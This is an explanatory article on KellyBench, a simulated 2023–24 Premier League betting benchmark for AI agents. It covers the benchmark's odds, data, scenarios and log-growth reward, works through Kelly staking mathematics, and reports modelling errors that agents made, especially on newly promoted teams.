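# How KellyBench Works: The Design of a Simulated Premier League Betting Environment for AI Agents

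## What is KellyBench, and how do betting odds work?

KellyBench is a simulated season of football betting for AI agents, meaning language models that act through tools over many steps without human help. General Reasoning, an AI research company in London, released it in April 2026. An agent starts with a sum of simulated money, the bankroll, and works through the 2023–24 English Premier League season one date at a time. On each date, it sees the day's matches and the odds that real bookmakers offered on them, places its bets and learns the results. Its goal is to grow the bankroll as much as possible over the long run. It has no internet access.

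The agent does most of its work between those steps, using files of past results and player statistics and a closed-off computer on which it can write and run code. It chooses its own strategy. Grady, Parker and colleagues (*KellyBench*, 2026) compare the task to the job of a quantitative betting fund: build a statistical model of football, compare its forecasts with the odds, bet where the odds look too generous, and revise the model as new results arrive. The models they ran needed between 500 and 1,000 tool calls (single actions such as running a script or placing a bet) to complete a season. The bankroll starts at £220, but the published results scale that up to £100,000, so a reported loss of £8,000 corresponds to £17.60 in the simulation. KellyBench is named after the Kelly criterion, a rule for deciding how much to stake.

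General Reasoning ran eight models on the first release, v1, with three seeds each (a seed is one complete, independent run through the season). The press reports describe those results. The paper now covers a revision, v1.1, with five models and five seeds per model. All five models still lost money on average.

General Reasoning was founded in 2025 by Ross Taylor, its chief executive, and Chengxi Taylor, its president, according to Entrepreneurs First, which backs start-ups. Kip Parker, the second author of the KellyBench paper, is also a co-founder, according to AI Engineer's *General Reasoning* (2026), a company profile from a conference organiser. The company's main product is OpenReward, a platform of environments in which developers train and test agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. KellyBench runs on OpenReward, which had more than 330 environments when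 its public beta opened in 2026. Ross Taylor was previously at Papers with Code, a site that linked machine-learning papers to their code, and then at Meta, where he led research on reasoning. Before either, he worked in quantitative finance and sports betting, according to AI Engineer's *Ross Taylor*. That background probably partly explains the choice of subject, though the company has given its own reasons.

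### Why football betting

The first reason is that most popular evaluations of language models, Grady and colleagues argue, set a precise task in a world that doesn't change. One of their examples comes from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks for agents, and involves writing a particular sampling algorithm as a 1992 paper describes it. An agent can do that very well without ever forming a view, finding out that it was wrong and changing it. Chengxi Taylor made a similar point in a conference talk, recorded as AI Engineer's *Scaling to Long Horizons* (2026). Coding tasks, she said, mostly take the form "do this and fix that", which leaves room for one or two solutions and not much creativity. General Reasoning hosts training environments as a business, so it has an interest in finding the present ones too narrow, though the complaint may still be fair.

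The patterns that a football model learns can change. A player may perform differently after a long injury, and some changes affect a whole league. Home advantage shrank at the end of the 2019–20 season, when pandemic rules kept crowds out of the stadiums, so models fitted to earlier seasons became biased. An agent that trains a model in August and never checks it again risks betting on outdated patterns.

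Football's advantage over general forecasting is repetition. Benchmarks such as ForecastBench and FutureX consist of questions about unrelated future events, so a good answer to one is little guide to the next. A league season poses much the same problem 380 times, with up to five prices on each match, or up to 1,900 in all. An agent therefore has many chances to notice that its forecasts are off. An observer can also check whether the agent turns good forecasts into good bets or loses its advantage by staking too much. Grady and colleagues think one-off questions are a poor test of that ability to turn forecasts into bets.

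Bets also settle quickly, about two hours after kickoff. The final score decides every bet on the match, and simple arithmetic gives the payout, so no person or language model has to judge whether the agent did well. Profit on shares is less clear-cut because it depends on the day the holder sells or values them.

A simulation of share trading was the obvious alternative, and several research groups have built one. Grady and colleagues see a difficulty in giving the agent the right information. A realistic trader reads the news, so a simulation of trading in, say, March 2024 needs everything a trader could have read by then and nothing later. If later material slips in, the agent can find out what happened next. If the builders supply only a little information to avoid this, the task no longer resembles trading. Football data are easier to handle because lineups, player statistics and results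 all belong to a match with a known date. The environment can provide them offline, in files that stop at the previous matchday, without recreating the internet as it was at the time.

This argument is good but slightly weaker than it looks. Football has its own news, especially about injuries, and KellyBench is convenient partly because it leaves most of that news out and so sets a narrower task. The difficulty with trading also doesn't look permanent. General Reasoning itself now offers a preview of BackSearch, a service that searches frozen archives of news and American company filings up to a date the user chooses. AI Engineer lists financial backtesting (trying out a strategy on past data) as one of BackSearch's uses.

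Chengxi Taylor's other reason was money. Sports betting is an industry, and an agent that could beat it might earn billions. A Kaggle competition, a data-science contest that ends with a score, has lower real-world stakes. KellyBench captures only some of this, because even an agent's largest bets never move the odds. In the same talk, she regretted that simulations contain too few other people with their own aims. KellyBench includes such people only through the past odds they produced.

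### The league and its two markets

The Premier League is the top division of English football. Each of its 20 teams plays every other team twice, once at home and once away, which makes 38 matches per team and 380 in total. The 2023–24 season ran from 11 August 2023 to 19 May 2024. In KellyBench, a matchday is a calendar date with at least one league match. The season had 120 matchdays, with just over three matches each on average, though some had only one. At the end of each season, the bottom three teams drop into the division below, the Championship, and three teams come up to replace them. Burnley, Luton Town and Sheffield United came up in 2023.

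Agents can bet in two markets. In the first, they bet on the match result, which can be a home win, a draw or an away win. In the second, they bet on whether the two teams will score over or under 2.5 goals in total. "Over 2.5" means three or more and "under 2.5" means two or fewer, so one of the two bets always wins. An agent may place several bets on the same match, in one market or both.

Professional funds would more likely use a third market, the Asian handicap, in which the bookmaker gives one team an imaginary head start in goals. Grady and colleagues concede that this market would have been more realistic, but they chose the simpler markets because the public data on them are better and because readers can follow the results without learning a new kind of bet.

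### From odds to probabilities

KellyBench uses decimal odds, which show how much a winning bet returns for each £1 staked, including the stake. A £10 bet at odds of 8.0 returns £80 if it wins, a profit of £70, and nothing if it loses. The simulation uses closing odds, the last odds offered before kickoff.

The implied probability of a bet is how often it must win for the bettor to break even. It equals one divided by the decimal odds, so lower odds imply a higher probability. At odds of 8.0, the implied probability is 12.5%, or one in eight. Someone who places eight £1 bets at those odds and wins one gets back the £8 they staked.

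The season opened with a single match, Burnley at home to Manchester City, the reigning champions. An agent that looked up the fixture saw the odds in the second column here:

| Bet | Decimal odds | Implied probability | Rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnley win | 8.0 | 12.5% | 11.8% |
| Draw | 5.5 | 18.2% | 17.2% |
| Manchester City win | 1.33 | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| **Total, result market** | | **105.9%** | **100%** |
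| Over 2.5 goals | 1.67 | 59.9% | 56.8% |
| Under 2.5 goals | 2.2 | 45.5% | 43.2% |
| **Total, goals market** | | **105.3%** | **100%** |

One of the three results has to happen, so their true probabilities add up to 100%, but the implied probabilities add up to 105.9%. The extra 5.9% is the overround, or vig, and it is how the bookmaker makes money. For example, a bettor who wants to be sure of receiving £100 whatever the result would have to bet £12.50 on Burnley, £18.18 on the draw and £75.19 on City, a total of £105.87. Only one of the bets will pay out, so the bettor is certain to lose £5.87. The goals market has a smaller overround of 5.3%, which happens to match the figure that Grady and colleagues give for the odds they used.

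Because of the overround, implied probabilities are all a little too high to serve as forecasts. The usual fix is to divide each one by their total so that they add up to 100%. For a City win, that gives 75.2 ÷ 105.9, or 71.0%. In general, if a market has odds o₁, o₂ and so on, the rescaled probability of the first outcome is (1/o₁) ÷ S, where S = 1/o₁ + 1/o₂ + …. The last column of the table lists the rescaled probabilities.

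This rescaling assumes that the bookmaker has spread the margin over the outcomes in proportion to their probability. In many betting markets, though, bookmakers cut the odds on outsiders by more than the odds on favourites, in which case 11.8% would still slightly overstate Burnley's chances. Other methods correct for this, but proportional rescaling is the simplest and is close enough for most purposes.

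### Edge

A bet is worth making, on average, when the outcome is likelier than the odds imply. Bettors call this having an edge. If p is the true probability of an outcome and o is the decimal odds, the expected profit on a £1 bet is

p × o − 1

and the bettor has an edge when that number is above zero. Suppose the rescaled probabilities for the opening match were exactly right. A bet on Burnley would then have an expected profit of 0.118 × 8.0 − 1, which is about −0.055, a loss of five and a half pence per pound. The draw and the City win come out at −0.055 as well. Proportional rescaling guarantees this, since p × o is then 1/S for every outcome in the market. A bettor who knows only what the odds already contain can choose among the three bets however he likes and will lose at the same average rate.

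If City's true chance of winning was 71.0%, a bet on it would usually have won but would have lost money on average. A £10 bet at 1.33 would make £3.30 about seven times in ten and lose £10 the other three, for an average loss of about 55p. To have an edge, a bettor needed good grounds for putting City's chance above 75.2%, more than four percentage points higher than the rescaled figure. For Burnley the gap was under one point, from 11.8% to 12.5%, but it was just as large as a proportion of the probability.

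But nobody knows the true probability of a football result. An agent has only its model's estimate, and if that estimate is bad, the edge calculated from it isn't real. Grady and colleagues print the log of one run by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on that first matchday. Its forecasting program gave Burnley a 40.1% chance of winning. At odds of 8.0, that implied an expected profit of about £2.20 for every £1 staked, which is implausibly large. The program also found an edge on the draw and on under 2.5 goals, so the agent staked £17 on Burnley, £6 on the draw and £5 on under 2.5 goals. City won 3–0, all three bets lost, and the £220 bankroll fell to £192.

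Losing those bets proves little by itself, since even on the bookmaker's figures Burnley would have won such a match about one time in eight. The forecast was a warning sign before kickoff because it gave a newly promoted team a 40.1% chance of winning and the champions 33.0%.

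## What data do agents get, and what is missing?

Agents get two datasets, one about matches and one about players. Both grow as the season goes on, but neither contains everything the bookmakers knew. Claude Opus 4.6 trained the program behind that Burnley forecast on ten seasons of past matches, about a third of what KellyBench supplies.

### Matches and players

The match data cover the Premier League from the 1993–94 season to the start of the simulated one. For the 2023–24 test, that is 30 seasons and more than 11,500 matches. The oldest records hold little beyond the score, and later ones add more:

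| From | Fields |
|---|---|
| 1993–94 | Date, teams, final score |
| 1995–96 | Half-time score |
| 2000–01 | Shots, fouls, corners, cards, referee |
| 2002–03 | Odds from several bookmakers, including the goals market and Asian handicaps |

An agent can therefore choose between a long history with few details and a shorter, more detailed one. Scores alone are enough to estimate team strength. To backtest a betting strategy, an agent also needs historical odds, which go back 21 seasons, or just under 8,000 matches. The Asian handicap odds are useful only as historical data, since agents can't bet in that market and the daily fixture list doesn't include those odds.

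The player data start in 2008 and cover far more competitions: the top divisions of England, Spain, Italy, Germany and France, the English Championship, domestic cups and the European club tournaments. For each match, agents get the lineups and each player's age, height, position, minutes, goals, assists, shots, cards, tackles and interceptions. Some records also include expected goals.

Expected goals, or xG, is the probability that a shot becomes a goal, as estimated by a statistical model from how often similar shots went in. The model uses details such as the shot's distance and angle. A team's xG for a match is the sum of the values for its shots. A team with one chance worth 0.4 and six long shots worth 0.05 each has an xG of 0.7, however many goals it scored. Premier League matches have historically averaged only 2.67 goals, so luck has a large effect on any single score, and xG is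 often a steadier measure of how well a team attacked.

Most of these fields describe what happened during a match, so an agent can't know them when it bets on that match. It has to use figures from earlier matches instead, such as a team's average xG over its last ten. The player data also let an agent rate a team by its players' records, including those of new signings from Spain or Germany. Grady and colleagues found that agents almost universally ignored this option and used simpler team-level figures. A person with two years' experience of football modelling, who attempted the same season for comparison, would have built more player-level features given more time. They also found the data fairly thin, mostly headline statistics that anyone could get, and so expected any remaining edges to be small.

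When the season begins, agents have data only from earlier seasons. After an agent places its bets and moves on, the environment settles them and adds the results and player statistics from the matches just played to a folder on the agent's computer. A quantitative fund would get its data in the same order. By May, the new data covers 380 matches, about 3% of the total but the most relevant part. The environment doesn't update the agent's models, so the agent has to open the new files and retrain them itself.

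### What agents can't see

Grady and colleagues list several kinds of data that they left out. One is tracking data, which record where every player is throughout a match. Tracking data matter most for judging defenders. The player data include tackles and interceptions, but a defender who discourages a shot by standing in the right place may get credit for neither. Agents also get no data on set pieces, such as corners and free kicks, at which some teams are much better than others. The match data include the number of corners but not their outcomes. Agents also don't get in-play data, a running account of a match in real time. This omission probably matters least, since agents can only bet before kickoff.

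The most serious omission is news, especially the lineups for the matches agents are about to bet on. Grady and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about this. They count lineups among the pre-match information the environment can supply when they compare KellyBench with trading simulations, but they say in their discussion of limitations that agents don't get the latest lineup news. Lineups probably arrive after the match with the other player statistics, so agents have to guess who will play when they bet.

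KellyBench uses closing odds, and bookmakers may know the lineups when they set these, because clubs announced them about an hour before kickoff. Suppose a home team would normally have a 50% chance of winning, but its best striker is missing from the lineup. The bookmakers raise the odds on a home win to 2.5, which imply a probability of 40%, or 38% after rescaling. The agent doesn't know about the striker, so its model still gives 50%, and it calculates an expected profit of 0.50 × 2.5 − 1, or 25%. If the odds are right, the bet has an expected return of 0.38 × 2.5 − 1, a loss of 5%.

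Errors like this don't cancel out over a season. When the news favours a team, its odds fall. The agent then sees no reason to back that team and may see false value in its opponent. Because the agent bets where its forecast and the odds differ most, it tends to pick matches where it is missing information. How much money it loses this way is unknown. Grady and colleagues say only that lineups may be public by the time of the closing odds, and they don't measure how far the news moves those odds.

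### Blending a model with the odds

They argue that an agent doesn't need all the facts, because it can recover some of them from the odds. They take this idea from William Benter, who ran a very successful betting operation on horse races in Hong Kong. His report *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems* (Benter, 2008; first published in 1994) describes a way to combine a model's probabilities with those implied by the public odds.

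The method has two steps. The bettor first builds a model from facts about the horses and jockeys, leaving out the odds. Then, on a second set of races, the bettor fits a formula that blends the model's probabilities with the market's. If m is the market's rescaled probability for a horse and f is the model's, the blended probability is

mᵃ × fᵇ ÷ T

where T is the sum of mᵃ × fᵇ over all the horses in the race, so that the probabilities add up to 100%. The weights a and b are the values that best fit the actual winners. If the model adds nothing, b comes out near zero and the blend is close to the market's own forecast. The second step needs fresh races because a model looks better than it is on the races used to build it, and would get too much weight.

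Sung and Johnson (2007), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of One- and Two-Step Conditional Logit Models*, tested Benter's method on 1,675 races at Wolverhampton, an English racecourse. They compared it with a simpler approach that puts the odds and the facts about the horses into a single model, fitting both on 1,110 races and betting on the other 565. To make the test hard, they used only the kinds of facts that an influential 1986 paper had published, such as speed ratings and jockeys' records, which bettors had had years to take into account. Both approaches made a profit, and Benter's made substantially more. This is encouraging but modest evidence for football, because it comes from one racecourse and Grady and colleagues describe the Premier League betting market as one of the most efficient in the world.

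Blending the model's probabilities with the market's would help even though the agent doesn't know the striker is missing. Suppose the agent's model gives 50% for a home win and 25% each for a draw and an away win, while the rescaled odds give 38%, 27% and 35%. With weights of 0.8 on the market and 0.2 on the model, the blended chance of a home win is 40.4%. The apparent edge falls from 25% to 1%, so a cautious bettor would skip the match.

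KellyBench suits the method because the data include two decades of past odds, enough to fit the weights, and because the agent can take its time. Sung and Johnson point out that a bettor at a racecourse learns the near-final odds only a minute or two before the start and has to do the second step in seconds.

Blending a model with the odds can't create an edge, because any profit has to come from something in the model that the odds lack. One seed of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro trained its model on only five columns of bookmakers' odds. According to Grady and colleagues, this added noise, and the seed lost 63.6%. An Opus 4.6 seed that had lost £28 on the opening match rebuilt its model as a mix of a goals model and the odds. Its bankroll later recovered from £135 to £219, almost exactly where it had started. This was only one run, so the new model may not have caused the recovery.

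The argument from Benter shows that bettors can profit despite missing information, but the data in KellyBench may still contain nothing that the odds have missed.

Blending the forecast with the odds also has a practical weakness, because the weights reflect how accurate the model is on average, and it may be far less accurate on a newly promoted team. For Burnley, blending with the same weights of 0.8 and 0.2 lowers the forecast from 40.1% to 15.9%, which still looks like a 27% edge at odds of 8.0.

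### Promoted teams

The match data contain nothing on Luton Town, who left the top division in 1992, the year before the records begin. Burnley last played in the Premier League in 2021–22 and Sheffield United in 2020–21. The player data do include the Championship, where all three clubs had just spent a season, but it is hard to tell how well success there carries over to the Premier League, because teams from the two divisions meet only occasionally, in cup matches. Promoted clubs also tend to change their squads over the summer, so even last season's record belongs to a partly different group of players.

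A forecasting program still has to produce a number for Luton despite the gap in the club's record. If it fills the gap with the league average, it rates Luton as a mid-table side. If it counts Championship wins the same as Premier League wins, it rates Luton even higher. Bookmakers offer long odds on Luton because they expect the team to struggle, so the program calculates a large edge in betting on it and may do so every week. This mistake was especially costly in 2023–24 because all three promoted clubs were relegated that season, whereas all three had stayed up the year before.

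Grady and colleagues report that 22 of the 25 seeds had no general way of handling promoted teams. They also write that no model implemented a general solution, which doesn't quite match that count, and they don't say what the other three seeds did.

Several agents noticed the problem but dealt with only part of it. On the first matchday, one seed of GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, realised that Luton had no past matches in the data and that its apparent edge was therefore an artefact. It wrote a rule to skip every Luton match and kept it all season, even though Luton's record grew by a match nearly every week. It also kept betting freely on Burnley and Sheffield United, although its forecasts for them had much the same fault.

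The error was large in one seed of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The seed trained its forecasting model once, on totals for 1993 to 2023, so its forecast for Sheffield United was based on the club's win rate over that whole period. It estimated an edge of 233% on the team, which was then bottom of the league, meaning an expected profit of £2.33 for every £1 staked. At odds of 8.0, for example, an edge that large would require a 42% chance of winning. The seed's bankroll fell from £220 to £40, though it also had other problems, such as declaring the season finished 39 times.

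Opus 4.6 made a different mistake. In several seeds, it recognised that an edge on a promoted team was implausible but bet anyway, saying it was following its model. Grady and colleagues treat this as a failure to act on a correct diagnosis. The environment's instructions may have contributed, because they forbid betting on intuition and an agent could reasonably worry that overruling its model would break that rule. However, Opus 4.6 was free to change the model.

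GPT-5.4, from OpenAI, came closest to a sensible approach. In one seed, it encoded team names so that an unfamiliar name had no effect and the bookmakers' odds determined the forecast. In another, it measured how many of a team's last 20 matches had been in the Championship. Grady and colleagues call the first approach an elegant "non-solution" because it defers to the market. That seems a little harsh, since a bettor who knows nothing special about a team has no edge on it, and deferring to the odds should lead to few bets on it. Skipping all three promoted clubs would have ruled out 108 of the season's 380 matches, leaving plenty to bet on.

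Grady and colleagues are right that there is very little evidence on Luton as a Premier League team, but the match data include more than 80 earlier cases of a club's first season after promotion. A better method would have been to calculate how those teams usually fared, give all three promoted clubs that rating in August, and adjust it as results came in. An agent could also have used the player data to rate the new signings.

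### The five scenarios

KellyBench has five versions, which its makers call scenarios:

| Season | Scenario | Matchdays | Starting bankroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–01 | New Millennium (training) | 97 | £100 |
| 2010–11 | Post-Crash (training) | 105 | £150 |
| 2020–21 | Covid Season (training) | 148 | £200 |
| 2023–24 | Recent Season (test) | 120 | £220 |
| 2023–24 | Recent Season, literature version (test) | 120 | £220 |

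Developers can use the first three to train agents and the last two to test them. Each covers a full season of 380 matches, so the number of matchdays depends on how widely the league spread its fixtures. The starting bankroll doesn't affect percentage returns. The literature version of the test adds a research report and more than 30 academic papers on football models, expected goals, forecast scoring and Kelly betting. Access to them didn't improve Opus 4.6's returns.

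The training seasons differ from the test in the data available, as well as in the football. If agents see only what came before, as the design requires, an agent starting the 2010–11 season has about two years of player data. One starting in 2000–01 has no player data and only seven seasons of match scores, without shots, cards or past odds. Without past odds, it can't backtest a betting strategy before the season or fit the weights for Benter's blend. Training on such early seasons may teach an agent to cope with scarce data, but not to use the richer data in the test.

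Grady and colleagues date the odds in the match data from 2002–03, yet one scenario covers the 2000–01 season, which agents can't bet on without odds. According to its description, the tool that displays the fixtures takes odds from the bookmaker Bet365 and, if those are missing, from Gamebookers or Interwetten. Odds from one of these substitutes may therefore exist for 2000–01, with fuller coverage starting in 2002–03. The tool shows the goals market only "where available", so the oldest scenario may offer bets on the match result alone. The paper doesn't confirm either point, but all of its published results come from 2023–24, so neither affects them.

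## How does the score follow the Kelly criterion?

All five scenarios give agents the same objective, which is to maximise the long-term growth of the bankroll. Grady and colleagues describe that instruction but don't print the full prompt, so their paper leaves open whether agents also learn the formula that scores them. The environment applies this formula at the end of every matchday. If W is the bankroll before the day's bets and W′ is the bankroll after they settle, the reward is

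ln(W′ / W)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A day that leaves the bankroll unchanged earns zero, a profit earns a positive reward and a loss a negative one. Opus 4.6's fall from £220 to £192 on the opening match earned a reward of ln(192/220), or about −0.136.

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the daily rewards add up neatly. If the bankroll goes from £220 to £192 and then to £200, the two rewards are ln(192/220) and ln(200/192). Their sum is ln(200/220), because the £192 cancels out. Over 120 matchdays, every bankroll except the first and last cancels in the same way, and the season's total is

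ln(final bankroll / starting bankroll)

That Opus 4.6 seed finished the season about 0.3% below its starting bankroll, so its rewards add up to about −0.003. Doubling the bankroll adds 0.693 to the total and halving it subtracts 0.693. The two amounts are equal because an agent that has lost half its money must double the rest to get back to where it started.

For a developer training an agent, 120 small rewards are more useful than one at the end of the season, since they make it easier to tell which decisions worked. The sum also simplifies staking. An agent that maximises its expected reward on each matchday, using only its current bankroll, also maximises its expected reward for the whole season. Ziemba and MacLean, in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, call the criterion "myopic" for this reason. An agent therefore doesn't need to plan its stakes months ahead, though it does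 need to keep improving its forecasts over the long run.

### Why the reward is a logarithm

The argument comes from Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). He imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before anyone else knows them. The teams are evenly matched and the bets pay even money. If the wire is always right, the gambler should bet everything each time and double his money. But suppose it is right only 60% of the time.

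Betting everything still gives the highest expected wealth. Each bet turns £1 into £1.20 on average, so ten bets turn £1 into £6.19 on average. But that average combines a 0.6% chance of having £1,024 with a 99.4% chance of having nothing. If the gambler keeps betting everything, he is certain to go broke eventually.

Kelly's alternative is to bet a fixed fraction f of the bankroll each time. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over a long run, about 60% of the bets win, so the average growth per bet, measured in logarithms, settles down to

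0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

This is highest at f = 20%, where it equals about 0.020, or growth of roughly 2% per bet.

Kelly said he used the logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets and the law of large numbers applies to sums, not because of how much the gambler values money. He wrote that a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings should instead maximise his expected profit each week. In KellyBench, winnings stay in the bankroll, so Kelly's argument for the logarithm applies.

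The case for Kelly staking depends on the long run, but a football season ends. Kelly accepted that when the number of bets is limited, the best strategy depends on how the gambler weighs a fortune against going broke. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, illustrates how long the long run can be with a coin that wins 51% of the time at even money, for which the Kelly stake is 2% of the bankroll. After 10,000 tosses, someone staking 2% is ahead of someone staking 1% by only half a standard deviation, which means about a 69% chance of being richer. The lead in standard deviations grows with the square root of the number of bets, so after 380 tosses, one for each match in a Premier League season, the chance is only about 54%.

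The models in KellyBench averaged between 115 and 360 bets per season, too few for a Kelly bettor to reliably finish ahead of a slightly bolder or more timid one. Grady and colleagues therefore can't justify the reward on that basis. The logarithm is better seen as their definition of doing well, which is reasonable for an agent instructed to grow its money over the long term.

### How large a stake?

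The same reasoning gives the stake for a bet at any odds. Let p be the probability of winning and r the net odds, meaning the profit on a winning £1 bet, which is the decimal odds minus one. An agent that stakes a fraction f of its bankroll multiplies it by 1 + rf if the bet wins and by 1 − f if it loses. The expected log growth is

g(f) = p × ln(1 + rf) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

To find the best f, differentiate and set the result to zero:

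pr / (1 + rf) = (1 − p) / (1 − f)

Multiplying out gives pr − prf = (1 − p) + (1 − p)rf. The terms containing f add up to rf, which leaves

f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

The top of this fraction equals the edge, p × o − 1, so the Kelly stake is the edge divided by the net odds. A bettor with no edge should bet nothing. With an edge of 10%, the stake is 10% of the bankroll at decimal odds of 2.0 but only 1.4% at odds of 8.0, because a bet at long odds loses much more often.

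The decimal odds on Burnley were 8.0, so r was 7, and Opus 4.6's program estimated a 40.1% chance of a win. The full Kelly stake was therefore (7 × 0.401 − 0.599) / 7, or about 31.5% of the bankroll, which is £69. The program was set to bet a quarter of that, which is 7.9% of the bankroll or £17.35, and the agent bet £17.

This formula covers one bet at a time, but Opus 4.6 also backed the draw. Kelly worked out the best stakes for a bettor who can back several outcomes of the same event. With the program's forecasts, his method stakes 34.1% of the bankroll on Burnley and 18.2% on the draw. These stakes are larger than the 31.5% and 10.7% that the simple formula gives for the two bets separately, because winnings from a draw would offset part of the loss on Burnley.

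Bets on different matches can also compete for the same bankroll, since KellyBench settles a whole matchday at once. This has little effect when the edges are small. By Thorp's formula, the right stake on each of two independent even-money bets with a 10% edge is 9.9% of the bankroll, compared with 10% for a single bet. The effect is larger when a bad model overestimates its edge on many matches. Four bets as attractive as Burnley appeared to be, each sized separately, would require 126% of the bankroll.

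### Fractional Kelly

The Kelly stake maximizes expected log growth only if p is right. The table below shows the expected log growth from a single bet on Burnley, using stakes based on the 40.1% forecast, if Burnley's true chance was 40.1%, 20%, or the market's rescaled 11.8%.

| Stake | Share of bankroll | Growth if true chance is 40.1% | Growth if 20% | Growth if 11.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | 31.5% | +0.240 | −0.070 | −0.197 |
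| Half Kelly | 15.8% | +0.195 | +0.011 | −0.064 |
| Quarter Kelly | 7.9% | +0.127 | +0.022 | −0.021 |
| No bet | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the market was right, a series of such bets at full Kelly would typically shrink the bankroll by about 18% per bet. Betting a quarter of that stake would reduce the loss to about 2% per bet, though no positive stake would make the bet a good one.

In the middle column, Burnley's chance is 20% at odds of 8.0, which would have made them an excellent bet with an edge of 60%. A full-Kelly bettor who believed the chance was 40.1% would still have lost money over a series of such bets, only because they staked too much.

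Ziemba and MacLean describe fractional Kelly as a mixture of the Kelly bet and cash. It reduces swings in wealth but generally leaves the bettor with less at the end. Many investors accept this tradeoff, but KellyBench doesn't reward smaller swings, because the daily rewards add up to the same total however the bankroll reached its final value. An agent in KellyBench therefore has a good reason to bet less than full Kelly only if its forecasts are likely to be too high.

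An agent that thinks Burnley's chance is equally likely to be 30% or 50% should bet as if it were 40%, because for any given stake, expected log growth rises linearly with p. Uncertainty alone is therefore no reason to bet less. But the bets with the largest apparent edges are often the ones where the forecast is wrong, as with the missing lineup news. Thorp similarly notes that forecasts of unusually high share returns tend to be too high.

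Fractional Kelly corrects for this in a simple way. Betting a fraction c of the Kelly stake is exactly the same as betting full Kelly with the forecast changed to

c × p + (1 − c) / o

which is an average of the agent's probability and the implied probability. For Burnley at quarter Kelly, that is 0.25 × 40.1% + 0.75 × 12.5%, or 19.4%. This is why quarter Kelly does so well in the 20% column.

Fractional Kelly therefore resembles Benter's method of blending a model with the odds, but is cruder. Its serious weakness is that averaging with the implied probability shrinks an apparent edge but never removes it, so an agent that relies on fractional Kelly will still place every bet its model rates as profitable. Benter's blend uses the market's rescaled probabilities, which are lower than the implied ones, so it can remove the edge entirely.

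Thorp also gives a rule of thumb that betting c times the Kelly stake yields c × (2 − c) of the maximum growth when edges are small and the forecasts are right. Half Kelly yields 75% of the maximum growth, and quarter Kelly about 44%. Double Kelly yields no growth, and betting more than that shrinks the bankroll in the long run.

Smaller stakes also make deep losses much rarer. Even with correct forecasts, a full-Kelly bettor who plays indefinitely has about a 50% chance that the bankroll will at some point fall to half its starting value. The chance is about 12.5% at half Kelly and under 1% at quarter Kelly.

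Thorp acted on this in a 1994 trial of a sports betting system. He and a computer scientist started with $50,000, set their stakes by the Kelly criterion and deliberately kept their estimates of their edge low. They made $123,000 over 101 days of betting.

### Growth and the quality of forecasts

Grady and colleagues give a second formula, which ties growth to how good the agent's forecasts are. It applies to a bettor who spreads the whole bankroll over every possible outcome, in proportion to how likely the bettor thinks each one is. Someone who thinks there is a 54% chance of over 2.5 goals would put 54% of the money on over and 46% on under. The bettor can do this without looking at the odds. Kelly showed that it is the best plan when the odds contain no bookmaker's margin.

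Call the true probability of an outcome t, the agent's probability p and the market's q. Without a margin, the decimal odds are 1/q. The bettor has a share p of the bankroll on the outcome that happens, so the bankroll is multiplied by p/q. Averaging the logarithm over all the outcomes gives an expected growth of

Σ t × ln(p/q) = Σ t × ln(t/q) − Σ t × ln(t/p)

where Σ means adding up over the outcomes. Each sum on the right is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. Growth therefore equals the market's distance from the truth minus the agent's. The bettor makes money in the long run if its forecasts are closer to the truth than the market's, and loses money if they are further away.

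The formula also relates growth to log loss, a common measure of forecasting error. A forecast's log loss is −ln of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. On average, growth equals the market's log loss minus the agent's.

Suppose the true chance of over 2.5 goals is 55%, the agent estimates 54% and the market's odds imply 50%. The market's divergence from the truth is 0.0050 and the agent's is 0.0002, so the log of the bankroll grows by about 0.0048 per match on average. Over 380 such bets, one after another, that would typically multiply the bankroll by about six.

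The formula that Grady and colleagues give leaves out the bookmaker's margin, and the odds in KellyBench include one. If the overround is v, the odds fall from 1/q to 1/(q × (1 + v)). Whatever happens, this bettor's bankroll is smaller by a factor of 1 + v, and the growth formula becomes

market's divergence − agent's divergence − ln(1 + v)

At an overround of 5.3%, the last term is about 0.052. In the example, it turns growth of 0.0048 into a loss of 0.047 per match, even though the agent's forecast is far better than the market's.

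Spreading money over every outcome is a poor strategy when the odds include a margin, because the bettor pays the margin on bets that mostly cancel out. Kelly also covered this case, under the name "track take", and his answer was to keep some of the bankroll in cash. With a margin, the odds on over 2.5 goals in the example would be about 1.90. An agent that believes the chance is 54% has an apparent edge of 2.6%, so the Kelly criterion has it bet 2.9% of its bankroll on over, bet nothing on under and keep the rest. Its expected growth is about +0.0009 per match.

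By holding cash, the agent has avoided a heavy loss, but the bookmaker's margin still reduces its growth rate by about four-fifths compared with fair odds. Over 380 bets, the bankroll would typically grow by about 41%, compared with a sixfold increase at fair odds.

The margin can also eliminate the opportunity. If the true chance were 52% and the agent knew it, the agent would be a better forecaster than the market but would still have no edge, because the odds imply 52.65% for both over and under.

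### Average ROI and log growth

The reward measures log growth, but the headline results use return on investment (ROI), which in KellyBench is the percentage change in the bankroll over the season. Bettors often use the term for profit per pound staked instead. Single runs rank the same by either measure, because a higher total reward always means a higher ROI. The rankings can differ when the measures are averaged over several runs.

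If one seed doubles its bankroll and another loses half, their ROIs are +100% and −50%, which average +25%. Their log growths are +0.693 and −0.693, which average zero. Average ROI is always higher than the return implied by average log growth, unless every seed finishes with the same bankroll, and the gap widens as the results spread out. If one of a model's five seeds gained 150% and the other four each lost 30%, its average ROI would be +6%, and it would top the KellyBench table as the only model in profit. Its average log growth would be −0.10, equivalent to a loss of about 10%.

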